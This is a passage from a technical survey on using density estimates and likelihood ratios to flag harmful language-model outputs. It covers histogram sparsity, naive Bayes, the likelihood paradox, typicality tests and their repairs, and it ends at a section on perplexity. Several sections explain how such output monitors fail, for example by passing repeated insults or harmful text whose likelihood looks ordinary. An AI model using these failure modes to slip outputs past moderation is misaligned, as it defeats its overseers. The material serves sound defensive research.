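The counts are large enough to support these decisions. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% interval for the top bin's ratio is about 28 to 43, well above 9.999. Treating estimated densities and class shares as exact and putting them into Bayes' rule is a general method, and Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *Density Estimation* list it as one of the main uses of density estimates.

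Even in one dimension, a histogram estimate depends on where the bins start. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, plots the lengths of 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser twice, with bins of the same width but different starting points. The two histograms look similar overall, but they could give a reader different impressions of the width of the left-hand peak and the distance between the two peaks. In a classifier, shifting the bins can move an output across the threshold.

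### Counting the cells

Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Ten bins on each of 20 axes give $10^{20}$ cells. Many text encoders output vectors of 768 numbers, so even two bins per axis give $2^{768}$ cells, or about $10^{231}$. A histogram over the tokens themselves needs no bins, because each distinct text is its own cell, but a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens.

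A billion training examples could occupy at most one in 100 billion of the $10^{20}$ cells. Real outputs cluster, so a new one is more likely to land in an occupied cell than that fraction suggests. But even if outputs used only three of the ten bins on each axis, about 3.5 billion cells would remain, and the 11,000 examples above could occupy at most about three in a million of them. Some texts, such as stock refusals, recur word for word, but a moderator has little need for a statistical model of those.

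In an empty cell, both counts are zero and the estimated ratio is 0/0. A common repair is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary example of each class to every cell. With $K$ cells, $N_H$ harmful and $N_B$ benign examples in total, and $n_H$ and $n_B$ in the cell, the ratio becomes

$$\hat L = \frac{(n_H+1)/(N_H+K)}{(n_B+1)/(N_B+K)}$$

With the same training data as before, the likelihood ratio for an empty cell among $10^{20}$ is $(10^{20}+10{,}000)/(10^{20}+1{,}000)$, which differs from 1 by about $10^{-16}$. A ratio of 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged, so the classifier gives every output in an empty cell the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and passes it.

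Smoothing also outweighs the evidence in occupied cells. One harmful example and no benign ones give a ratio of about 2, so the classifier would pass an exact copy of a training output labelled harmful. It would take nine harmful examples in the same cell for the ratio to exceed the threshold of 9.999.

Adding a much smaller constant doesn't solve the problem. If the imaginary examples add up to almost nothing across all cells, the ratio in an empty cell approaches $N_B/N_H$, which is 10 here. That is just above the threshold, so the classifier would flag every output that lands in an empty cell, only because there are ten times as many benign examples as harmful ones. A one-class histogram would also flag nearly everything, since an empty cell has an estimated benign density of zero.

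### How slowly the error falls

Wider cells would contain more examples, but they would also average over outputs that differ more. The mathematics of this trade-off shows how much data a histogram needs. Let $h$ be the width of a cell, $d$ the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. The Carnegie Mellon notes bound the expected squared error of the estimated density, for data in a unit cube, by

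$$L^2h^2d + \frac{C}{nh^d}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the true density and $C$ is a constant. The left-hand term is the squared bias. A histogram gives the whole cell one value, so it is wrong by up to the slope times the cell's diameter, $h\sqrt{d}$. The right-hand term is the variance, which comes from chance variation in the counts. A cell of volume $h^d$ receives roughly $nh^d$ examples, and fewer examples make a noisier count.

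Halving the bin width cuts the squared bias to a quarter in any number of dimensions. It also doubles the variance in one dimension, but in 20 dimensions it multiplies the variance by $2^{20}$, about a million. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the width that minimizes the total squared error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the error shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the best width for a billion examples gives about 1,000 bins in one dimension, but only two or three per axis in 20 dimensions.

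A kernel density estimate avoids fixed cells. It puts a small smooth bump on every training example and adds the bumps up, with the width of the bump, called the bandwidth, playing the part of $h$. If the density has bounded curvature as well as a bounded slope, the squared error shrinks as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Histograms cannot make use of the extra smoothness, as Balakrishnan (2016), in *Probability and Mathematical Statistics I*, points out. The rates imply the following increases in data to halve the squared error:

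| Dimensions | Histogram | Kernel estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 64 times |
| 768 | about $10^{116}$ times | about $10^{58}$ times |

Starting accuracy also gets worse as dimensions are added. Balakrishnan calculates, leaving out constants, that for densities with a bounded slope, a squared error of 0.1 takes 32 examples in one dimension and a million in ten. In a similar calculation for kernel estimates, a set of course notes titled *The curse of dimensionality* finds that matching the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension takes about 63,000 in eight. Constants can matter a great deal, but *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (2015) reports a similar pattern for a specific density. A kernel estimate of a standard bell-shaped density needs more than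 a million examples in ten dimensions to be about as accurate as it is with 50 in one.

The rates are minimax, meaning that no estimator can guarantee a faster one for every density of the same smoothness. A better general-purpose estimator would therefore not solve the problem. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) observes that the kernel estimator's slow rate holds for almost any density, not just for worst cases. The kernel estimator would therefore perform badly even where a better-suited method could do well.

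Squared error may not be the right target, because a detector only has to determine which side of the threshold an output is on. Ruff and colleagues make a similar point about one-class detection: estimating a full density amounts to finding its boundary at every possible threshold, but a detector uses only one. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to a narrower one when data are limited. The rates above are therefore not a limit on every detector.

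In another respect, squared error is too lenient on errors where the benign density is low, because the likelihood ratio divides by that density. An error of 0.001 hardly matters where the density is 1, but where it is 0.0001, the same error can change the ratio 11-fold. A detector does most of its flagging in these sparse regions. Silverman shows that a kernel estimate with a fixed bandwidth tends to have spurious bumps in the tails, and that smoothing them away blurs the detail in the middle.

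### Why distances become less informative

Nearest-neighbour methods judge an output by the training examples closest to it instead of using a grid. For example, they might flag an output if most of those examples are harmful. But *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) cites results suggesting that the idea of a nearest neighbour may not even be "qualitatively meaningful" in many dimensions.

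A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. Suppose every coordinate of every point is drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The squared difference between two points on one coordinate then averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Over $d$ coordinates, the average of the sum grows in proportion to $d$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The distance itself therefore averages about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation that stays close to 1. In 768 dimensions, the average distance is 39.2.

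The nearest of 1,000 other points would be about 36.4 away from a typical point, and the farthest about 42.0, only 15% farther. In two dimensions, the farthest would typically be dozens of times as far away as the nearest.

In high dimensions, collecting more data brings the nearest neighbour closer only very slowly. *The curse of dimensionality* gives a lower bound on the average distance to the nearest of $n$ points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional cube. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* treats this unavoidable sparsity as one of several reasons why nearest-neighbour search can become meaningless.

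Kernel estimates also become less reliable in high dimensions because they weight each training example by its distance. With a bell-shaped kernel and a bandwidth of 40, the nearest of the 1,000 points would get only about 15% more weight than the farthest, so the estimate would be almost the same everywhere. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearest point or two would account for almost all of the estimate. Only a narrow range of bandwidths in between is useful, and the best bandwidth in one region may be wrong in another.

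Whether this ruins a detector depends on how many coordinates carry information about harm. Suppose that harmful outputs differ from benign ones by two standard deviations on ten of the 768 coordinates and not at all on the rest. The squared distance between two benign outputs averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78. The harmful shift adds 40, about half a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Measured on the ten relevant coordinates alone, the same shift is 4.5 standard deviations. If harm instead shifted all 768 coordinates by half a standard deviation each, it would add 192 to the squared distance and be fairly easy to detect. Extra dimensions hurt detection mainly when they are irrelevant, which is why Ruff and colleagues warn that noisy or irrelevant features can mask anomalies.

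### Assuming independence

Every way round the curse of dimensionality involves assuming something about the data. The simplest assumption is that the features are independent within each class. The joint likelihood is then a product of one-dimensional likelihoods, and the posterior log-odds are a sum, as Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, set out:

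$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\frac{p(x_k \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x_k \mid \text{benign})}$$

The naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent within each class, so it can estimate a separate histogram for each feature. With ten bins on each of 20 axes, it needs 200 counts per class instead of $10^{20}$, and each histogram uses all of that class's training data.

The drawback of naive Bayes is that it counts correlated evidence more than once. Suppose that the words "solvent", "reagent" and "reflux" are each 20 times as common in harmful outputs as in benign ones, but always appear together. Seeing all three is no more informative than seeing one, so the correct ratio is 20. Naive Bayes multiplies the three ratios and gets 8,000. At a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability of harm is 0.2%, but the classifier gives 44%. Raising the threshold won't fully fix this,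 because the error also changes how outputs rank. Outputs with many overlapping clues rise above outputs with fewer but independent ones, so an ordinary chemistry lesson can outrank a real violation.

Terner and colleagues keep the one-dimensional log ratios but learn a weight for each instead of fixing every weight at 1. In the chemistry example, weights of one third would give the correct ratio of 20. In their simulations with 32 features, this method had a lower error rate than both naive Bayes and logistic regression on the raw features once the training sets were large. It still scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that are harmful only in combination, unless someone adds interaction terms.

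A less drastic assumption lets some pairs of features depend on each other. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a method that links features in a graph without loops, which requires only one- and two-dimensional densities. Twenty features need at most 19 links. With ten bins per axis, each link has a table of 100 cells, for a total of at most 1,900 cells. *Breaking the Curse with BAND* (2026) also assumes that dependence is sparse, and derives an error rate whose exponent depends on a measure of that sparsity rather than on the full number of dimensions. Both approaches lose any dependence that their graph leaves out.

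### Shortening the context

For text, the usual independence assumption is that each token depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens, which gives an n-gram model. The "I am Sam" toy model was a bigram model ($n=2$). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, and the number of pairs does not grow with the length of the text. Fitting one n-gram model to benign text and another to harmful text gives a log-likelihood ratio that is a sum over tokens.

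The toy model also has empty cells, but on a smaller scale. Only "not" ever follows "do" in it, so it gives "I do like green eggs and ham" a probability of zero. Smoothing is much more useful here than on a grid of $10^{20}$ cells because the model can fall back on how common "like" is overall. Longer contexts make the problem worse again because there are about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible triples.

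Short contexts also lose meaning that depends on distant words. A safety sheet that lists which chemicals never to combine can share most of its word pairs with instructions for combining them. A bigram model would give the two texts similar ratios, no matter how much data it was trained on.

### Assuming a shape

A parametric model assumes that the density belongs to a family with a fixed number of adjustable values. A multivariate bell curve in 768 dimensions has 768 means and 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, far fewer values than the histogram's $10^{231}$ cells. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) contrasts the kernel rate of $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ with a parametric rate of $d/n$. At the parametric rate, doubling the data halves the squared error in any number of dimensions.

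If the true density does not have the assumed shape, some error will remain no matter how many examples one collects. The assumption is also hard to check because, as the same paper notes, testing it requires estimating the density.

Other methods keep the histogram but constrain it. *Beyond Smoothness* (2022) studies low-rank histograms, one version of which writes the table of cell probabilities as a sum of a few products of one-dimensional histograms. With 20 axes and ten bins per axis, five such products need about 1,000 numbers. *Multivariate Density Estimation via Adaptive Partitioning (I)* (2014) uses the data to choose where to divide the space, so regions where the density barely changes can stay in one large cell. Both approaches can avoid requirements that grow exponentially with dimension for suitable densities, but not for all smooth densities.

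Neural language models make weaker explicit assumptions. They use the same parameters for every context, so they can give a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has written before, based on what they learned from similar ones. This largely solves the empty-cell problem for text. But there is no comparable guarantee about the error, and even a model that fits its training data well can rank anomalies wrongly.

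### Reducing the number of dimensions

Data with many coordinates may vary in only a few ways, like points along a curved wire in a room. *Introduction to Machine Learning* advises never ignoring such structure, and language-model activations seem to have some of it. But an ordinary density estimate can break down on data with this structure. In the Carnegie Mellon notes' example, points lie exactly on a circle in a plane. The circle has no area, so the density on it is infinite, and the standard method for choosing a bandwidth gives zero. One has to measure probability per unit of length instead of area. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) makes this kind of correction for a broad class of lower-dimensional sets and shows that the modified kernel estimate converges to the true density.

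The notes also suggest the more modest aim of estimating a blurred version of the density with a fixed bandwidth. The error of this estimate falls at the same rate in $n$ whatever the dimension. But the bound on its variance still contains $1/h^d$, which is about a million for a bandwidth of 0.5 in 20 dimensions. According to the notes, it's also unclear how to choose the bandwidth, and too much blurring would merge harmful outputs with the benign ones around them.

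A detector can also compress each output $x$ into a short summary $t(x)$ and build its histogram on that. The likelihood ratio of the summary has a simple relation to the original one:

$$\frac{p(t \mid \text{harmful})}{p(t \mid \text{benign})} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x) \mid t(x)=t,\ \text{benign}\big]$$

The ratio computed from a summary of an output is the average of $L(x)$ over the benign outputs that share that summary. If the summary records only the topic, ordinary router instructions and a guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi fall in the same histogram cell. If that cell holds 1% of benign outputs and 1% of harmful ones, both texts get a ratio of 1, although the correct ratio is very low for the instructions and very high for the guide. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise, but both texts would still get the same ratio.

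### Histograms of detector scores

The summary loses no information needed for detection if outputs with the same summary have the same likelihood ratio. A perfect detector's score would have this property, and a good detector's score may come close. A histogram can therefore be useful as a second stage, applied to another detector's scores on a set of labelled outputs. Dividing the scores into bins and counting the benign and harmful outputs in each turns a score on an arbitrary scale into an estimated likelihood ratio, which the decision rule can use with any prior and losses. The histogram cannot separate outputs that received the same score.

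Estimating the ratio in one dimension usually takes a manageable amount of data. In a bin with 100 benign and 100 harmful outputs, the estimated ratio has a standard error of about 14%. Combining two detectors with ten bins each takes 100 cells, which is still practical. Instead of using bins, one can fit a smooth curve to the log ratio, as Terner and colleagues do for single features, or require the estimated ratio to rise with the score, which removes dips caused by chance.

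Measuring very high ratios still requires a lot of data. If a bin has a ratio of 9,999 and contains half of all harmful outputs, it contains 0.005% of benign ones. Getting 100 benign outputs in that bin would require about two million benign outputs in total.

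## Why high density does not mean normal

A detector that flags improbable outputs relies on the assumption that normal outputs are the most probable ones. That assumption can be false even when the detector uses the exact benign distribution.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Each sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion of them, so their combined probability is 13%. About 97% of the time, 100 tosses give between 84 and 96 heads. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time, but a detector that flags improbable sequences would rate this one as the most normal of all.

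### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the runs with about 90 heads. The typical set of a distribution contains the sequences whose average surprise is close to the distribution's entropy $H$, which is the expected value of $-\log p(x)$:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) \;-\; H\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 nats per toss (a nat is a unit on the natural-log scale), while the all-heads run has an average negative log-probability of only 0.105 nats per toss. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the typical set contains the runs with 86 to 94 heads, which together have a probability of about 87%. With 1,000 tosses and the same $\epsilon$, the typical set holds nearly all the probability but still excludes the all-heads run, which is the most probable sequence.

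The same thing happens with continuous data. In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 1,000, so a typical sample has a log-density about 500 nats below the centre's. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre, and the chance of one landing within 25 units is less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Samples rarely land near the centre because the region there has so little volume. Halving the typical distance raises the density by a factor of about $10^{163}$, but a ball of half the radius has only about $1/10^{301}$ of the volume.

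Repetitive or simple strings can score as more likely than normal text. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, a language model may give each token of the next repetition a probability of 0.98. Two hundred such tokens have a total surprise of 4 nats, compared with 600 for prose that averages 3 nats per token. Correcting for length doesn't help, because the repetition has a perplexity of about 1.02 and the prose about 20. A detector that flags only improbable text would therefore pass an output that repeats the same insult 50 times. In some tests on text, raw language-model likelihood has had an AUROC close to zero, which means it almost always scored anomalous text as more likely than normal text.

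### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this kind of failure in image models. They used Glow, a model that converts images into Gaussian noise through invertible steps and can therefore compute a density for any image. They trained one version on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored unseen images from these sets and images from two unfamiliar sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers).

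The scores below are in bits per dimension, the average surprise per pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the SVHN house numbers. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not explain the gap.

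The same reversal occurred in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. It did not depend on when training stopped. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10.

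Newer models have the same problem. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) used likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. They got an AUROC of 0.063 with a flow (the family of models that includes Glow) and 0.064 with a diffusion model. Researchers call the result a paradox because neither kind of model generates images that look like SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10.

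### Rival explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, nearer the dense middle, because its pixel values have roughly the same averages but vary less. For a restricted version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the model's parameters. Reducing the variance of images by greying them also raised their likelihood.

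This calculation uses the mean and variance of each pixel, but not how pixels vary together. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, point out that a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance, but does not overlap it. They found that a flat boundary separates MNIST from FashionMNIST perfectly, and that a neural network with three hidden units correctly classified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

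**Typicality.** A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed that the unfamiliar images, like the centre of the Gaussian, have high density but lie outside the typical set. This would explain why the models never generate them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a more general typicality test worked well on the standard comparisons, and concluded that the failure of likelihood does not by itself show that a model is badly calibrated.

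Kamkari and colleagues object that the typicality explanation requires some overlap between the two datasets. If no CIFAR-10 image could be an SVHN house number, the true CIFAR-10 density would be zero on SVHN, and a perfect model would rank every SVHN image last. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, had already questioned the assumption that the datasets never overlap, because even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere.

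In moderation, some overlap between the benign and harmful distributions seems likely because people make labelling mistakes. If one in a million examples labelled benign is actually the same short threat, mislabelled each time, that threat has a probability of $10^{-6}$ under the estimated benign distribution, which is far higher than the probability of almost any particular 300-token answer.

**Low entropy.** Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of incoming data into two parts. If the data come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $p_\theta$, then

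$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model fits the incoming data. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied those data are and does not depend on the model. Simple data have low entropy, which can raise their likelihood by more than the poor fit lowers it.

For example, a perfect model of the coin matches the coin's own tosses exactly, so their divergence is zero and their average log-likelihood is −0.325 per toss. Under the same model, a two-headed coin has a divergence of 0.105 and an entropy of zero, so its average is −0.105. The two-headed coin therefore scores as more normal than the coin the model describes.

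This formula also holds for discrete data, so it applies to tokens. However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how far entropy explains the image results, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also concede that a perfect model would give unfamiliar data a log-likelihood of minus infinity if its distribution did not overlap with that of the training data. They accept that poor fit may be part of the cause, since real models don't do this. *Resultant* (2024) adds that differences in complexity cannot explain failures on datasets of similar complexity.

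If people and simple classifiers can easily separate these datasets, the failure may come from errors in the models' density estimates. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10 pixels, and its density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the Gaussian reached 0.865. A flow with 44 million parameters gave its training data a much higher likelihood than the Gaussian did, but its AUROC was only 0.5. A better likelihood on normal data therefore does not guarantee better detection. Kamkari and colleagues summarize work by other researchers who found that flows mainly model local pixel patterns, which many kinds of images share.

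Poor fit cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kamkari and colleagues found that a FashionMNIST flow scored MNIST digits higher than images it had generated itself. A model's density is, by definition, correct for its own samples, so this is strong evidence that an accurate density can produce the wrong ranking.

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox through volume. A region can have a very high density but contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy thinner, lower-dimensional regions.

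Their illustration is a three-dimensional mixture of two clusters, a flat sheet of normal data and a thread of unfamiliar data. If both are 1 unit wide in their long directions and $10^{-7}$ units thick in the others, and only one sample in a million comes from the thread, the density at the thread's centre is still ten times that at the sheet's centre. The thread is thin in one more direction than the sheet, which multiplies its density by $10^7$ and outweighs the factor of $10^6$ lost to its rarity.

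Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out around an input. They flag the input if either its likelihood or its dimension is low. The method works on flows and diffusion models but has no direct equivalent for token probabilities, because a discrete string has no surrounding volume. It could be tried on embeddings.

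The explanations are partly compatible. Simple data tend to have both low entropy and low dimension, and a model's bias toward local patterns may determine which simple data it scores highly. *Resultant*, however, describes the cause as unresolved.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable guide even if the model were perfect and dimension caused no problems. They start from the principle that whether something is abnormal depends on the thing itself, not on how someone records it. For example, converting a photograph to another format without losing information does not change what it shows. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore give the same result after any continuous, invertible change of representation.

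Density does not behave this way. If $z = f(x)$ is the new representation, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

The Jacobian determinant in the denominator measures how much $f$ stretches volume around $x$. Stretching a region spreads its probability over more volume, which lowers its density.

Even a change of scale can reverse a density ranking. Suppose that a detector records each text's perplexity, and that the natural logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. On the log scale, a perplexity of 30 has 1.9 times the density of a perplexity of 10. Converting to the original scale divides each density by the perplexity, so 10 has 1.6 times the density of 30. A detector that flags low densities would therefore rank the text with perplexity 10 as more suspicious on the log scale and the text with perplexity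 30 as more suspicious on the original scale, although both scales contain the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh then show that there is almost no limit to such changes. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, one can stretch a single coordinate so that each point's new density equals its score. Another transformation makes the density the same everywhere, so a density detector can't rank the points. Requiring the new coordinates to follow a known distribution does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of any two points, such as a normal point and an anomaly, without changing the overall distribution.

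If we accept the principle, density alone cannot define an anomaly. A defender of density methods could reply that nobody chooses coordinates at random, and that a good embedding puts similar texts close together. Le Lan and Dinh agree that representations can carry useful knowledge, but they want researchers to state and justify that assumption, which seems right. The argument shows that density methods depend on the representation. It does not show that every density detector fails, and Just and Ghosal's Gaussian worked very well on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) likewise warn that perfect density estimation does not guarantee good anomaly detection.

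For language models, the argument applies to embeddings and activations. Rotating the vectors or rescaling each axis by a fixed amount multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking of outputs stays the same, but a nonlinear transformation can change it. Densities fitted at two layers of one model could therefore mark different outputs as abnormal, even if both fits were perfect and the later layer had lost no information.

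Unlike continuous densities, token probabilities don't change when the outcomes are relabeled. Renumbering the vocabulary leaves every text's probability the same, since discrete outcomes have no volume to stretch. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not carry over to discrete data, but they note the related problem that someone still has to decide which outcomes count as distinct. For example, suppose 20% of a service's replies are apologies, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.00002. A fixed error message that makes up 0.1% of replies is 50 times as probable as any one of those wordings, even though apologies as a group are 200 times as common as the error message.

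A likelihood ratio avoids the coordinate problem, because the same Jacobian appears in both densities and cancels:

$$\frac{p_Z(z \mid \text{harmful})}{p_Z(z \mid \text{benign})} = \frac{p_X(x \mid \text{harmful})\,/\,|\det J_f(x)|}{p_X(x \mid \text{benign})\,/\,|\det J_f(x)|} = \frac{p_X(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p_X(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

A one-class density detector's results depend on the choice of coordinates. The detector matches the ratio rule when harmful outputs are spread evenly, but a distribution that is even in one set of coordinates may be uneven in another. Choosing the coordinates therefore amounts to guessing where the anomalies are.

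### Repairs and their limits

Kamkari and colleagues compared several fixes using the same trained flows. The table gives the AUROC of each, with unfamiliar images as the positive class.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | Gradient size | Complexity correction | Background ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.722 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
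| CIFAR-10, CelebA (faces) | 0.391 | 0.433 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.516 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.200 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |

Likelihood already worked in the bottom two rows, and researchers often leave such cases out. Several repairs made the results there much worse. The last column, Kamkari and colleagues' own method, looks best, but its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate. Choosing those pairs in deployment would require examples of the unfamiliar data.

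#### Two-sided typicality tests

A typicality test flags inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Nalisnick and colleagues take a batch of $M$ inputs, average their negative log-likelihoods and measure how far the result is from the average on the training data. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out normal data and recording how large the gap usually gets.

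With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches, all ten-image SVHN batches, and about 1% of normal batches. Relying on batches is a problem in moderation because a single harmful answer usually arrives among thousands of benign ones and would barely change the average.

The test also fails when unfamiliar data have ordinary likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, almost the same range of likelihoods as FashionMNIST. The test flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches, even when each batch had 25 images. A guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi could likewise pass if its likelihood is similar to that of ordinary router instructions, while a stock refusal could be flagged for being too predictable.

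*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes another score based on typicality, the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input, and reports that it outperforms other methods on various benchmarks. Kamkari and colleagues' comparison does not support this as a general claim. The gradient score helped on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but reversed the ranking on both dataset pairs where plain likelihood worked.

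Changing coordinates can defeat a typicality test too, since the test still relies on density.

#### Complexity correction

Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of an input's complexity from its surprise. With $C(x)$ as the length in bits of the compressed file, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - C(x)$$

A high score means the model assigns the input a lower likelihood than its complexity would suggest. The correction removes much of the advantage of simple images, and it would do the same for a repeated phrase because the phrase compresses to very little.

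The correction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.835, but reduced it from 0.987 to 0.771 when the datasets swapped roles. It cannot help much when normal and unfamiliar data are equally complex. Harmful and harmless router instructions probably compress about equally well, so subtracting their compressed lengths would hardly change their ranking.

#### Ensembles

Averaging several models can reduce random errors, but it cannot remove an error they all share. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, and SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues instead subtracted the variance between models from their average log-likelihood, because they expected models to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They reported good results, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce them and saw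 no rigorous reason for the score to measure fit.

#### Ratios to a background model

Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the normal data. They intended the alterations to destroy what is distinctive about the data while keeping general background patterns. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first model's should then remove the background's contribution.

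Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why this can work. If $r$ is the background model, the entropy of the incoming data cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, r) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

But if the background model fits the incoming data very badly, the first divergence is large and the data look normal. That may be why the background ratio had an AUROC of only 0.302 with a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood reached 0.987. A background model trained on altered images of house numbers is unlikely to fit photographs of animals. The type of model may also have contributed to the low score, since Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN rather than a flow.

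#### Newer work

Researchers are still proposing repairs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the problem in flows. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that most existing repairs reduce the model's output to one number or a few. Its method uses the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution from many simpler ones. But like the original typicality test, the method tests batches.

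*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) treats several of the older repairs as likelihood ratios that assume different distributions for the unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues use a model of background patterns, Serrà and colleagues use the distribution implied by a compressor, and plain likelihood implicitly assumes a uniform distribution. None of these distributions describes harmful text in particular, so although a ratio to a background model can show that a text differs from the benign data in a way that general patterns do not explain, this might be as true of the Faroese poem as of a harmful answer. With enough harmful examples, a developer can replace the background model with a model of harmful text.

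## Scores from a single language model

A service that already runs a language model can use the model's token probabilities to score text with little extra computation. The oldest score of this kind is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. Later methods use the same probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to refuse a request.

### Total, average and windowed surprise

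The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

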